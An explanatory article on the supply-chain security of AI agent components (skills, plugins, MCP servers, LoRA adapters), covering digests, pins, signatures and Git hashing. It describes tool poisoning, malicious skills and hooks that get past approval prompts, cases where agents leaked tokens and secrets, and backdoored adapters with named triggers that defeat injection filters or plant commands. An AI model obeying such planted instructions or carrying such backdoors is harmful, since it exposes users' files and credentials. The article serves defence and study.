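# Skills, plugins, MCP servers and model adapters as an AI agent's software supply chain: what pinning, integrity checks and provenance can guarantee

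## What are these components, and what do digests, pins and signatures mean?

An AI agent combines a language model with a program that can read and write files, run commands and send requests over a network. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two such programs. Users extend them with components that other people write, mostly skills, plugins, MCP servers and model adapters. Any of these can change what the agent does with its user's files, passwords and network connection, so it matters where a component came from and whether it is still the one the user accepted.

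A software supply chain is the route that software takes from its authors to the machine that runs it, including every person, service and build computer along the way. Engineers who defend supply chains rely on digests, pins, lock files, signatures and provenance records. A user can use these to establish that some bytes are the same as before, that the holder of a certain key approved them, or that a certain build service produced them, but not that the bytes are safe to run.

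### One request through an agent

Suppose a user types, "Take the totals from invoice.pdf and add them to our accounts database." The agent program assembles the model's context, a text containing the request, the program's standing instructions and short descriptions of the available skills and tools. The model can only produce text, so to see inside the PDF it writes a request for a tool, which is a function that the agent program can run itself or pass to another program. The agent program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and returns the context to the model, which then requests another tool or writes its answer. This loop can repeat many times for a single user request.

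A model's request may be checked before the tool runs. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of security in the MCP ecosystem, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) place this check in the agent program, which intercepts a request, such as one to delete a file, and waits until the user or a policy approves it. On their reading of the research, this approval is the main line of defence and often the only one.

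A skill can contain both text that the model follows and code that the machine executes. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. One of the format's own examples, pdf-processing, is for extracting text from PDF files, filling in forms and merging documents. The agent program loads a skill in stages. At startup, the model gets only the name and description of every skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The program loads the full SKILL.md once the agent activates the skill, and the other files only when a task needs them. In the invoice example, the model finds that pdf-processing fits the task and reads its instructions, which include running `scripts/extract.py`.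 The agent program runs the script and returns the text of the invoice.

The accounts database sits behind an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common format for connecting models to outside tools and data, and dates from late 2024. The project reports close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits, though this is not a count of users (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The design company Figma offers a server that lets an agent place its output on Figma's canvas, and the database company Supabase offers one for its databases. A server can run as a process on the user's own machine or as a remote service (Model Context Protocol, 2025). With a remote service, the user never holds a copy of the program.

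The exchange with a server has a fixed order, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) lays down in its current specification:

1. The agent program sends the request `tools/list`, and the server returns its tools.
2. The model selects one of them.
3. The agent program sends `tools/call` with the name of the tool and the arguments, here perhaps a table and a row of totals.

The server's result then goes back to the model. Each entry in the list is a tool definition, which under the Model Context Protocol (2025) has a name, a plain-language description, an input schema and some optional display fields. The model has little other information when it chooses a tool, and the server's author wrote all of the text in the definition.

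A plugin is a package that can bundle skills, commands that the user types, settings for MCP servers, and hooks. Hooks are scripts that the agent program runs automatically at fixed moments, such as after every file change, without any request from the model. An accounting department might put the PDF skill and the database settings into one plugin, so that a new colleague can install both in one step. Each part then acts at the same point as it would if installed separately.

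A model adapter is a small set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, that the user loads on top of a base model. The most common type is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A firm might use one to make a general model write letters in its house style. The other components change what the model reads or what the agent program can run, while an adapter changes how the model turns its context into output. An adapter contains no prose for a user to inspect.

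### Marketplaces and dependencies

Users find most components in a marketplace or registry, a catalogue that lists components and where to fetch them. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a marketplace is a directory with a file named marketplace.json, which lists each plugin's name and source. Anyone can set up a marketplace, and an administrator can require it on every machine in an organisation. A plugin's source can be a folder next to the catalogue, a Git repository somewhere else, a zip file, a package from npm (a large public registry of JavaScript code), or a directory that a command produces on the user's machine. The person who runs the catalogue, the person who wrote the plugin and the company that stores the files can therefore be three different parties.

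A component may also depend on other software. If `extract.py` uses a library for reading PDFs, that library is a dependency of the skill. The PDF library may need an image library, which may need a compression library. The image and compression libraries are transitive dependencies, packages installed because another package needs them. The user who picked the skill didn't choose them and may not know they are there. Under Agent Skills, authors should make scripts self-contained or document their dependencies clearly. But documenting a dependency only names it, and the same name can refer to different bytes at different times.

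### Digests and the hash function

The remedy starts with a cryptographic hash function, which takes data of any length and computes from it a short value of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a standard choice, yields 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same digest, and a change of one character gives an entirely different one. A user who recorded the digest of a script at the time of review can compute it again after the next download and compare:

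```
recorded:  sha256:<DIGEST-OF-REVIEWED-SCRIPT>
computed:  sha256:<DIGEST-OF-DOWNLOADED-SCRIPT>
```

There are infinitely many possible files and only 2^256 digests, so some different files must share a digest. The method depends on nobody being able to find them. In a collision attack, the attacker looks for any two different files x and y with H(x) = H(y), where H is the hash function, and can design both. In a second-preimage attack, someone else has already chosen x, and the attacker must find a different y with the same digest. Finding a SHA-256 collision by brute force takes on the order of 2^128 attempts, and finding a second preimage takes about 2^256. The version control system Git needs resistance to both attacks, according to its developers' plan for replacing its hash function.

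With a second preimage, an attacker who had no part in writing a skill could replace any published skill without changing its digest. A collision helps only an attacker who prepared or influenced the harmless file that the user approved. This requirement protects users of agent components less than it may seem to, because the author of the harmless version may well be the attacker.

Accidents are a different question from attacks, and the arithmetic is short. Among n files there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly n²/2. Each pair agrees by chance with probability 1/2^256. The chance that any two files share a digest is therefore about

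n²/2 × 1/2^256 = n²/2^257,

an approximation that holds while the result is small. For a billion files this is 10^18 divided by 2.3 × 10^77, or about 4 × 10^-60. Even the older and shorter SHA-1, with 160 bits, is ample against accidents. GitHub (2017) worked out that five million programmers who each made one commit per second would have about an even chance of a single accidental collision before the Sun becomes a red giant.

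### Pins, lock files, signatures and provenance

Whoever controls a repository can make some version names point to different content, including the label `latest`, a branch such as `main` and a tag such as `v1.2`. A digest is immutable, as is the identifier of a Git commit (one recorded state of a repository), because each is computed from the content, so different content gets a different name.

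A pin is a recorded choice of one version. People use the term for both a version label such as `v1.2` and a commit, but only the commit fixes which bytes the user gets.

A lock file extends this to a whole installation. It lists every package, the transitive dependencies included, with its exact version and ideally its digest. Where the author of a script wrote "PDF library, version 2 or later", the lock file has one line for each package that the installer in fact chose:

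```
pdf-library          2.3.1   sha256:<DIGEST-A>
image-library        1.0.4   sha256:<DIGEST-B>
compression-library  5.2.0   sha256:<DIGEST-C>
```

A signature links a file to a key held by a person or an organisation. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may hold. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and a digest of the file, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes, though that person may be dishonest or may have stolen the key. Unlike pins, signatures also work for versions that do not exist yet, because a user who trusts the key can accept next month's release without knowing its digest beforehand.

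Provenance is a record of where an artifact came from. It lists the source repository and commit, the build service that turned the source into the finished file, and the build steps. It matters because people usually review source code but install a separate package built from it.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact. Provenance commonly takes this form, such as "Build service `<BUILDER>` made the file with digest `<DIGEST>` from commit `<COMMIT>` of repository `<REPOSITORY>`." Anyone could write that statement if it didn't need a signature. A user who relies on the signed statement has to trust the build service and its key. How much a signature proves in practice depends on how the signing system ties keys to identities.

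### How a Git commit covers every file

A commit identifier is a single short value, yet it fixes every file in a repository. The reason lies in how Git stores data. It keeps everything as objects and names each object by the hash of its content, with a small header in front that gives the object's type and size. A blob holds the content of one file, without the file's name. A tree corresponds to a directory; it lists names, and for each name the file mode (whether the file is executable, for example) and the hash of a blob or of another tree. A commit holds the hash of the top-level tree, the hashes of any commits directly before it, the author, the time and a message. For the PDF skill it looks like this:

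```
commit <COMMIT-HASH>
  tree <TOP-TREE-HASH>
    SKILL.md        blob <SKILL-HASH>
    scripts/        tree <SCRIPTS-TREE-HASH>
      extract.py    blob <EXTRACT-HASH>
```

If someone changes one character in `extract.py`, its blob gets a new hash. The `scripts` tree contains that hash, so the tree's hash changes too, as do those of the top-level tree and the commit. Nobody can alter, rename, add or remove a file without changing the commit identifier, unless they can make two different objects with the same hash. Each commit also contains the hashes of its predecessors, so the identifier fixes the recorded history as well. It doesn't cover anything outside the repository. If `extract.py` fetches a library from elsewhere, the commit fixes the line of code that names the library, but not the library's bytes.

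All of this is only as strong as the hash. LWN, a news site on Linux and free software, makes the same point about Git, which has used SHA-1 since the beginning.

### What the SHA-1 collision of 2017 broke

In February 2017, *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented the first practical collision for SHA-1. The research institute CWI Amsterdam and Google had made two PDF files with different visible content but the same digest. According to SHAttered's *We have broken SHA-1 in practice*, this took more than 2^63 SHA-1 computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor and 110 years on a single graphics processor. That is about 100,000 times faster than brute force.

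The attack broke the assumption that a SHA-1 signature belongs to only one document. In the researchers' example, a victim signs a rental contract with a low rent, and the signature is equally valid for another contract with a high rent. The attack also caused unplanned damage in Subversion, another version control system, which used SHA-1 to avoid storing the same file twice. A repository of the WebKit browser project became corrupt when it received both PDFs.

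The technique did not break second-preimage resistance. GitHub explained at the time that it produces a colliding pair from scratch and cannot match an object that already exists, so nobody could use it to replace arbitrary published code. The two PDFs did not collide inside Git, because Git hashes its header together with the file. An attacker would have had to compute a new pair for Git, which GitHub estimated would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

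According to GitHub, an attacker with such a pair would persuade a project to accept the innocent half, wait for the maintainers to sign a commit or tag that contained it, and then distribute a copy of the repository with the malicious half. The signature would still verify, because it covers only the commit or tag object, which refers to the files by their SHA-1 hashes. A repository that already held the innocent half would be protected, because Git compares the bytes and would reject the malicious half, so the danger is to people who make a fresh copy. The pair needs a small block of carefully chosen, random-looking data, which is easiest to hide in a binary file. In a skill, an image or a template would hide it better than SKILL.md, and an adapter's weights are entirely binary.

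The known technique leaves a pattern in the bytes that software can recognise from just one of the two files. GitHub began rejecting such files in March 2017, and Git has used a hardened SHA-1 that detects them since version 2.13.0. Git's list of planned breaking changes also records chosen-prefix attacks in 2019 and 2020, and the 2020 attack again took about 2^63 operations. These attacks give a forger more freedom because the two files can begin with different content of the forger's choosing. Git's developers believe it is protected against the known attacks, but they expect new ones.

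Git's developers picked SHA-256 as the successor to SHA-1 in 2018. According to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026), contributors have scheduled Git 3.0, which makes SHA-256 the default for new repositories, for spring 2027. GitLab has supported the new format for a year. GitHub has announced a private beta, with general availability to follow some months later. Existing SHA-1 repositories will keep working, and the developers have no plan to retire the format, so 40-digit SHA-1 pins and 64-digit SHA-256 pins (both in hexadecimal) will circulate together for years. A 40-digit pin still protects well against a stranger who wants to swap a file, but protection against an author who prepares a colliding pair in advance depends on whether the detection code recognises the method used.

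## Why does installing a skill, plugin or MCP server amount to running code?

A pin or digest fixes a component's bytes, which matter because they lead to commands on the user's machine. The agent program may start a command itself, because of a hook, a settings entry or a specially marked line in a skill, or the model may request one after reading a sentence that the component's author wrote. Either way, unless someone has set up a restricted environment, the command runs with the user's permissions and can open the same files and use the same saved logins as any program the user starts. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) describes installing a plugin as giving a third party's code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables (named values that programs inherit at startup, often including access keys). Model adapters act through a model's weights instead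 and need separate treatment.

### Hooks run without the model's choice

A hook ties a command to an event. A Claude Code plugin that tidies the layout of every file the agent edits could contain this entry:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PostToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Edit|Write",
        "hooks": [
          { "type": "command", "command": "${CLAUDE_PLUGIN_ROOT}/tidy.sh" }
        ]
      }
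    ]
  }
}
```

The `PostToolUse` event occurs after a tool has finished. The matcher limits it to the tools that edit and write files, and the last line names a script in the plugin's folder. Whenever the model edits a file, Claude Code runs `tidy.sh`, and the model cannot prevent this.

Anthropic's hooks reference lists hook events at the start and end of a session, in every turn and around every tool call. A session-start hook runs before the user types anything. The reference warns that command hooks have the user's full permissions and can change or delete any file the user's account can access. A plugin's hooks run in parallel with the ones the user wrote.

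Hooks can also make an agent safer. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hook inspects shell commands before they run and blocks any that contain `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. But a hook can also approve a request on the user's behalf. Gaire and colleagues regard the user's approval as the main defence, and a plugin's author can include a hook that gives that approval. Red Hat cites a demonstration by researchers at PromptArmor in which a malicious hook got past Claude Code's approval prompt and hidden instructions then made the agent send out the user's files.

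In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run hooks from settings files, including those that come with a project, until the user accepts a trust dialog for the folder. When a script starts a session with the `-p` option, Claude Code shows no dialog and treats the folder as trusted, so hooks in a freshly downloaded repository run without anyone having approved the folder.

### A local MCP server starts from a command line

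An agent program usually connects to a local MCP server through stdio, short for standard input and output. Model Context Protocol defines this transport in terms of a subprocess: the agent program launches the server, and the two exchange lines of text over the input and output channels that every process has. The user's settings therefore contain a command line. For the accounts database it might be:

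```json
{
  "accounts": {
    "command": "python",
    "args": ["accounts_server.py"]
  }
}
```

The agent program runs `python accounts_server.py` as if the user had typed it, and can request the server's list of tools only after the server has started. By then, any code that Python executes on opening the file has already run, whether or not the model ever selects a tool. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy accepts that a malicious server has arbitrary code execution "by virtue of being run". Stdio is not a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach), and the policy leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server.

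The Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends stdio for local servers because only the agent program can then reach the server, whereas other processes on the machine may be able to reach one that listens on a network port. The guidance also recommends, but does not require, that agent programs run local servers in a sandbox with few permissions.

An MCP server can also reach the user's machine through the text of its tool definitions. Putting instructions for the model in that text is called tool poisoning. For example, the description of a currency converter might end by telling the model to read the user's address book before every task and add the contents to its next web search. Once the definition enters its context, the model can follow this instruction with the file reader and search tool it already has, without ever calling the converter. A remote server can do the same even though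 none of its code runs on the user's machine, and its operator can add the instruction after the user has accepted the server.

Tool descriptions can also steer a model without giving it instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites experiments in which descriptions written for the model, without regard for human readers, reliably influenced which tool it selected. A skill's name and description can do the same even if the agent never activates the skill, because the model receives them at startup.

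### How a sentence in a skill becomes a shell command

Once the agent program starts a script from a skill, the script runs like any other program. A skill that consists only of prose can cause commands to run too. The following one, adapted from an example in Anthropic's documentation, summarises recent changes to a project stored in Git:

```
---
name: summarise-changes
description: Summarises changes that the user has not committed yet.
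---

Run git diff HEAD and summarise the result in two or three points.
```

The operating system never executes this file. The command comes about in these steps:

1. The user asks, "What have I changed today?" The model picks the skill by its description, and the last line of the file enters the context.
2. The model reads that line and writes a request for the shell tool, with `git diff HEAD` as the command. A shell is the program that carries out typed commands.
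3. The agent program checks the request against the user's permission settings, asks the user if they require it, and passes the command to the shell.
4. Git prints the changes, the agent program adds them to the context, and the model writes its summary.

A harmful command in the last line would go through the same steps. The model might object in step 2, or the user in step 3, but a skill's author can weaken step 3 with the `allowed-tools` field in SKILL.md, which lists tools that the model may use without asking the user for permission for the rest of that turn. Anthropic advises users to review a project's skills before trusting the folder, because this field can grant broad access.

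A traditional injection attack exploits a program that mistakes data for code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* argues that a skill has no boundary between the two. Some filters protect a model by looking for instructions in documents that should contain only information, such as emails or web pages. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that such a filter can't distinguish an attacker's instructions in a skill, because every line of a skill is an instruction.

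Whether an instruction is harmful can also depend on the context. A line that uploads a backup to a server is useful if the user's company owns the server, but it is theft if a stranger does. *Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through skill files, takes 23 skills and inserts 30 instructions that an agent should never carry out and 41 whose legitimacy depends on the context. In the mildest version of the attack, the attacker can add only one line to the skill's text.

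Anthropic's original version of the example has no sentence telling the model to run Git. It has this line instead:

```
!`git diff HEAD`
```

The exclamation mark makes Claude Code run the command while it prepares the skill. The command's output replaces the line, and the model receives only the finished text. The user gets much the same summary, but the model no longer makes the decision in step 2.

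Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) tested whether a model could stop a malicious skill from running commands. Datadog, which sells monitoring for coding agents, had found a skill that posed as a leaderboard for Claude Code users and told the agent to upload the user's GitHub access token. The researchers redirected the upload to their own address and ran the skill with the model Opus 4.6, which recognised the theft and refused. They then moved the commands into lines with an exclamation mark. Claude Code ran these before the model saw anything, and the model afterwards said it would not execute the skill. Administrators can turn this feature off with `disableSkillShellExecution`, but that doesn't block commands the model requests after reading the skill's text.

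### Execution by the operating system and through the model

With hooks, server launches and exclamation-mark lines, a fixed condition starts a fixed command. The same event starts the same command each time, and the agent program can log it. Claude Code's debug log can record the event, the command, the plugin it came from, how the run ended and how long it took. It doesn't record what the script did while it ran. A line reporting that `tidy.sh` finished without an error doesn't show which files it read, and the script may behave differently tomorrow. To see what a script does, a defender has to monitor files and network connections at the level of the operating system.

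Execution through the model is probabilistic, so the same sentence can produce a command in one run and none in the next, depending on the model, its settings and the rest of the context. Datadog's researchers later gave the leaderboard skill, in its plain-text form, to the newer Opus 4.7. In their tests it consistently ran the skill without recognising the theft. They don't report the number of runs, and they caution against reading the result as a guarantee about any model version. The result still shows that one model's refusal is weak evidence that its successor will refuse.

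The agent program can log the commands that the model requests, since they all pass through it, but it is harder to determine why the model requested them. If the context held the user's question, three skills and forty tool definitions, no record links a deleted file to a particular sentence in that context. An investigator could repeat the task many times with and without a suspected skill, a comparison that Anthropic recommends for testing whether a skill works. This would show how much the skill raises the probability of the deletion, but it could not establish what caused the original one.

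The security company Noma's 2026 report *Lethal by Design* centres on this difference. According to Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026), Noma analysed "hundreds" of popular MCP servers and skills that organisations had deployed and sorted them by eight categories of risky capability. It found that 76% of the MCP servers in organisations had high-risk capabilities and 62% of the popular skills had at least one risky characteristic. One in four popular MCP servers allowed arbitrary code execution. The most common category was the ability to change state or data, which Noma found in 60% of MCP servers and 57% of skills.

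These figures count what components can do, which is not evidence of malice. The accounts server in the invoice example would count as able to change data, but it has to write to a database to be useful. The figures of 76% and 62% also rest on different criteria, so they don't show that MCP servers are riskier than skills. Security Boulevard doesn't give the exact sample size or the rules for categorizing components, and Noma sells protection against the risks it measured.

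A skill can contain scripts and fixed commands as well as text, and an MCP server supplies text to the model in its tool definitions and results. Noma therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it says defenders can observe and log MCP calls but cannot trace the effects of skills. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* describes a defender who sees a skill load and later sees a deleted file, but can only guess whether the skill caused the deletion. That is right about text in a skill, but the effects of text from an MCP server can be hard to trace too. An organisation that logs every MCP call knows which tool the model called and with what arguments, but not whether a poisoned description prompted the call.

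### The dispute over MCP's launch command

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* criticized how the official MCP SDKs, which programmers use to build MCP into their applications, start local servers. The programmer gives the SDK a command and its arguments, and the SDK runs them. If the command starts an MCP server, the application gets a connection. Otherwise, the application gets an error, but the command has already run. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, OX's researchers noticed this in GPT Researcher, an application that let users enter the launch command for their own server. Any operating system command a user entered ran on the machine that hosted the application.

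OX calls this a design flaw at the core of MCP. It reports executing commands on six live platforms, making more than 30 disclosures to software makers and obtaining ten CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). Its headline figures are much larger, at 150 million downloads, 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The figures for downloads and vulnerable instances don't measure how many systems OX showed it could take over.

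Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change the design and called the behaviour expected. According to ITPro, Anthropic replied that this is not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change", meaning the change to the settings file. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio and to say that developers who use the kits are responsible for secure code.

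Anthropic has the better argument about the mechanism. A local transport has to start a program, and that program can do whatever its author wrote. OX illustrates the danger with a launch command that deletes every file, but `accounts_server.py` could delete the same files when launched with `python accounts_server.py`, which is the kind of command the kit is meant to run.

The argument from permission is weaker, because it applies to a person who edits the settings on their own computer. In several of the products that OX Security tested, an outsider could submit the launch command over the network without the machine owner's approval. At least five of these products, including IBM's LangFlow, did not require a login. OX also reports that the agent in the code editor Windsurf could write to the settings file. Hidden instructions from a website led the agent to add a server, whose command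 then ran without any further action by the user. Cantina, another security company, says the risk lies in such situations, where a model, a user's input or a writable file can set the launch command.

The MCP project had already dealt with part of this. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, warned that agent programs with one-click installation could run a server's command without showing it. The project adopted his proposal, which requires such programs to display the whole command, warn the user and wait for approval. Each agent program therefore has to implement the permission on which Anthropic relies; the SDK does not supply it. Delimarsky notes that users may still approve a harmful command, that such a command may look legitimate, and that programs may implement the check badly. Even when the check works, users see which program will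 start but learn little about what it will do.

OX's remedies have problems of their own. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic, lists four:

- The SDK runs only what a manifest, a fixed declaration of the server's command, specifies.
- The SDK blocks high-risk commands by default.
- Developers have to set an explicit "dangerous mode" flag before they can use launch arguments that vary.
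- Marketplaces require security manifests signed by developers whose identity they have verified.

OX's findings weaken the case for a list of permitted commands. The agent-building tool Flowise already had such a list, and OX bypassed it in one step by using an option of a permitted command. OX's table of CVEs includes a second product with the same weakness. Launchers such as `python` and npm's `npx` exist to run other people's code, and a list that excluded them would block many ordinary servers. The flag would not stop anyone who sets it without thinking, but it takes little work to add and would show code reviewers that a web form is connected to a launch command. Manifests would keep outsiders from supplying their own commands, but they would not protect against a server whose author is the attacker, even with a verified signature.

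Most of the fault in OX's cases therefore lies with applications that let outsiders set the command. But OX's objection that developers are not security engineers has some merit, because the kits made a serious mistake easy and gave no warning.

Anthropic took a similar position in another case, which Red Hat describes. Researchers at Pluto Security found that Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, took text from files in a project folder and passed it to the model through the trusted channel for hooks. Five texts that looked like ordinary project conventions all caused Opus 4.6 to leak environment variables and local secrets. Anthropic closed the report, reasoning that the user had trusted the folder and therefore the instructions inside it. On this view, one approval covers everything that follows from it. Red Hat points out that the user agrees only to install the plugin,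 but a skill can then invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server.

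## What can a model adapter change, and what does checking its file show?

A model adapter can affect what an agent does because it changes the model's output, which includes tool requests. It can do this without a launch command and without adding text to the context. With a bad adapter, an agent can request a command that no user, skill or tool definition called for. This mainly concerns people who run open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a model that only its maker can run doesn't accept adapters from a public hub.

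### A small update to a large matrix

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, its weight matrices. At each step it multiplies such a matrix W by a vector x, a list of numbers that represents part of the text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, normally changes every number in W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving W as it is and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted weight is

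W + (α/r)BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and the constant α scales the update. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so a new adapter doesn't change the model.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values that an adapter of rank r adds to a matrix as r × (inputs + outputs). At rank 16, an adapter for a 4096 × 4096 matrix adds 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 values, or 0.78% of the matrix's 16,777,216. Adapters usually cover many matrices, but their files are still small. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of an adapter for Llama-2-7B as about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model.

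A small update can still have a large effect on selected inputs. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a. Leaving out the factor α/r, the update adds b(a·x) to the output, where a·x measures how far x points in the direction of a. Take a = (0, 0, 1) and b = (5, 0, 0):

```
x = (2, 1, 0)    a·x = 0    added to the output: (0, 0, 0)
x = (2, 1, 3)    a·x = 3    added to the output: (15, 0, 0)
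```

The adapter has no effect on the first input. If a certain phrase gives x a large third entry and ordinary text does not, the adapter acts only when the phrase appears. A rank-16 adapter adds up 16 such terms, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions it has no effect along at least 4,080 independent input directions. In practice, ordinary text rarely makes a·x exactly zero, so real adapters usually have some effect on it too. Useful adapters have the same form as malicious ones, and nothing in the file distinguishes a direction that picks out business letters from one that picks out an attacker's phrase.

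### Code that runs on loading

With some file formats, loading the weights from disk can run code before the weights are used. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can save weights with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can include calls to Python functions. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that an attacker who controls the instructions can run arbitrary code on the machine that opens the file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) shows a harmless pickled model beside a copy in which an attacker has embedded the command `rm -rf /`.

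A safetensors file contains only numbers and a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of them. It has no instructions to carry out, so loading it can't run code the way loading a pickle file can. Custom model code is a separate risk, whatever format the weights are in. Some repositories include Python files for an unusual model design, and the Transformers library from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, runs them if the user sets `trust_remote_code`.

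Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 recent, popular repositories on Hugging Face and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. The count includes all kinds of models, not just adapters. Hugging Face scans such files, and of the 8,859 with a valid result, it had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A "safe" label doesn't prove that a file is harmless. *PickleBall* (2025) reports two backdoored models, built for the study, that got past two leading scanners. It also found that repositories with both pickle and safetensors versions had 1.70 billion downloads a month, though this doesn't show which version users loaded. Someone choosing an adapter can avoid the problem by accepting only safetensors files and leaving custom code switched off.

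### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

An adapter's weights can carry a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. No file format prevents this, because the backdoor is stored as ordinary weight values.

A backdoored adapter takes little effort to make. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained an adapter that turns the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels each incoming prompt as benign or as a prompt injection. Lelle added a few injection prompts to 546 correct training examples. The added prompts began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were wrongly labeled benign. With 10 of these poisoned examples, 1.7% of the test injections containing the phrase got past the filter, and with 25, all 60 did. Average success over three runs rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to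 94% with 24. The 7B version of the model was easier to attack, with 58% success after five poisoned examples.

An attacker could publish this adapter as a security tool, and anyone who knew the phrase could bypass the tool. References to RFCs (numbered internet standards documents) that weren't in the training data also triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, but similar references to ISO and other standards triggered it only 17% of the time.

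An earlier paper, *The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, 2023), showed that an adapter can make an agent run an attacker's command. The adapters were trained on one consumer graphics card for LLaMA-33B, which ran in an agent built with the LangChain framework. When a user asked the agent to download and install the editor VS Code, the model wrote a shell command that fetched a script from the attacker's address and ran it. The script was harmless, and the test used 100 rephrasings of the request. The paper's most effective method, FUSION, trains an exaggerated backdoor for a few steps and adds the result to a benign adapter. FUSION failed to make the agent send phishing emails, but a simpler method had a 63% success rate.

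The planted command still has to pass the agent program's permission check. But a user who asked for an installation expects a download command, and the attacker's differs from a genuine one mainly in its address.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor makes an adapter worse at its advertised task. They trained a coding adapter and a mathematics adapter for Llama-2-7B and added examples that made the model answer questions about OpenAI with the name Amazon. About 1% to 2% of the usual amount of training data was enough to plant the backdoor.

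| Experiment | Base model | Success on trigger | Behaviour without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, injection filter, 25 poisoned examples | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100% | Accuracy 95.7%, the same as the clean adapter |
| Dong and colleagues, software installation | LLaMA-33B | 86% of requests led to a working malicious command | No activation on 100 unrelated commands |
| Liu and colleagues, coding | Llama-2-7B | 85% | Coding score 0.194, clean adapter 0.198 |
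| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | Mathematics score 0.299, clean adapter 0.302 |

A user who compared these adapters on ordinary tasks would have had no reason to reject the backdoored ones. The experiments used small or old models, and success rates on current large models could be higher or lower. These are also laboratory results, and Dong and colleagues found no trojaned adapters in a database of reported vulnerabilities.

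### Combining adapters

Users often load several adapters at once or merge them, which in the simplest case means adding their updates to the same base weights. The other updates sometimes suppress a backdoor. Dong and colleagues took an adapter for LLaMA-33B, made with the simpler method, that put a phishing link into answers almost every time its trigger appeared. When they combined it with each of four publicly available fine-tunings of the same base model, the backdoor's success rates were 0%, 0.4%, 21% and 92%. FUSION adapters were much more robust, with success rates between 80% and 100% across twelve combinations of fine-tuning and model size.

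A backdoor can also avoid the interference by sitting mostly in a part of the adapter that the useful skill doesn't need. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which combine information from different positions in the text, and feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately. When Liu and colleagues deleted the feed-forward part of their backdoored mathematics adapter, the backdoor's success rate fell from 92.5% to 35%, while the mathematics score stayed the same or rose slightly.

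In LoRATK, a later version of this work, the attacker trains a backdoor in the feed-forward matrices only and merges it, without further training, into someone else's adapter that changes only attention matrices, so the two updates never overlap. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that reran the attack, reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 98–99% of the test requests before the merge and 9–10% afterwards. The attack succeeded 95–96% of the time on another model, but the survey discounts this figure because that model already had weak safeguards.

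Results for image generators vary similarly. In *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), a backdoor that replaces one object with another worked 99.8% of the time when its adapter was loaded alone and 91.6% of the time with four adapters loaded. The success rate of a backdoor for artistic styles fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and the quality of normal images also declined.

Combining adapters can trigger an attack. *LoRango* (2026) describes pairs of adapters for image generators in which the hidden parts of each adapter roughly cancel out until its partner is present. Adapters loaded alone produced the attacker's result in 2.8–4.6% of cases, while matched pairs produced it in 97.9% and 98.7% on two versions of Stable Diffusion. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports a related effect in language models, where adapters that are harmless alone become harmful once merged, without any special phrase in the input. Using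 two or three adapters gave the attacker the best balance between effect and effort.

A hub that inspects each adapter separately would miss such a pair, and it can't realistically test every combination, because 100,000 adapters form about 5 billion pairs. A user needs to test only the combination they plan to run.

### Detection and unseen attacks

Some detectors look for backdoors in the weights without running the model. The idea follows from the rank-1 example. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response may concentrate the update in a few strong directions, while a broad skill spreads it over many. If σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ are the strengths of the separate directions (the singular values), the share of the strongest is

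E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

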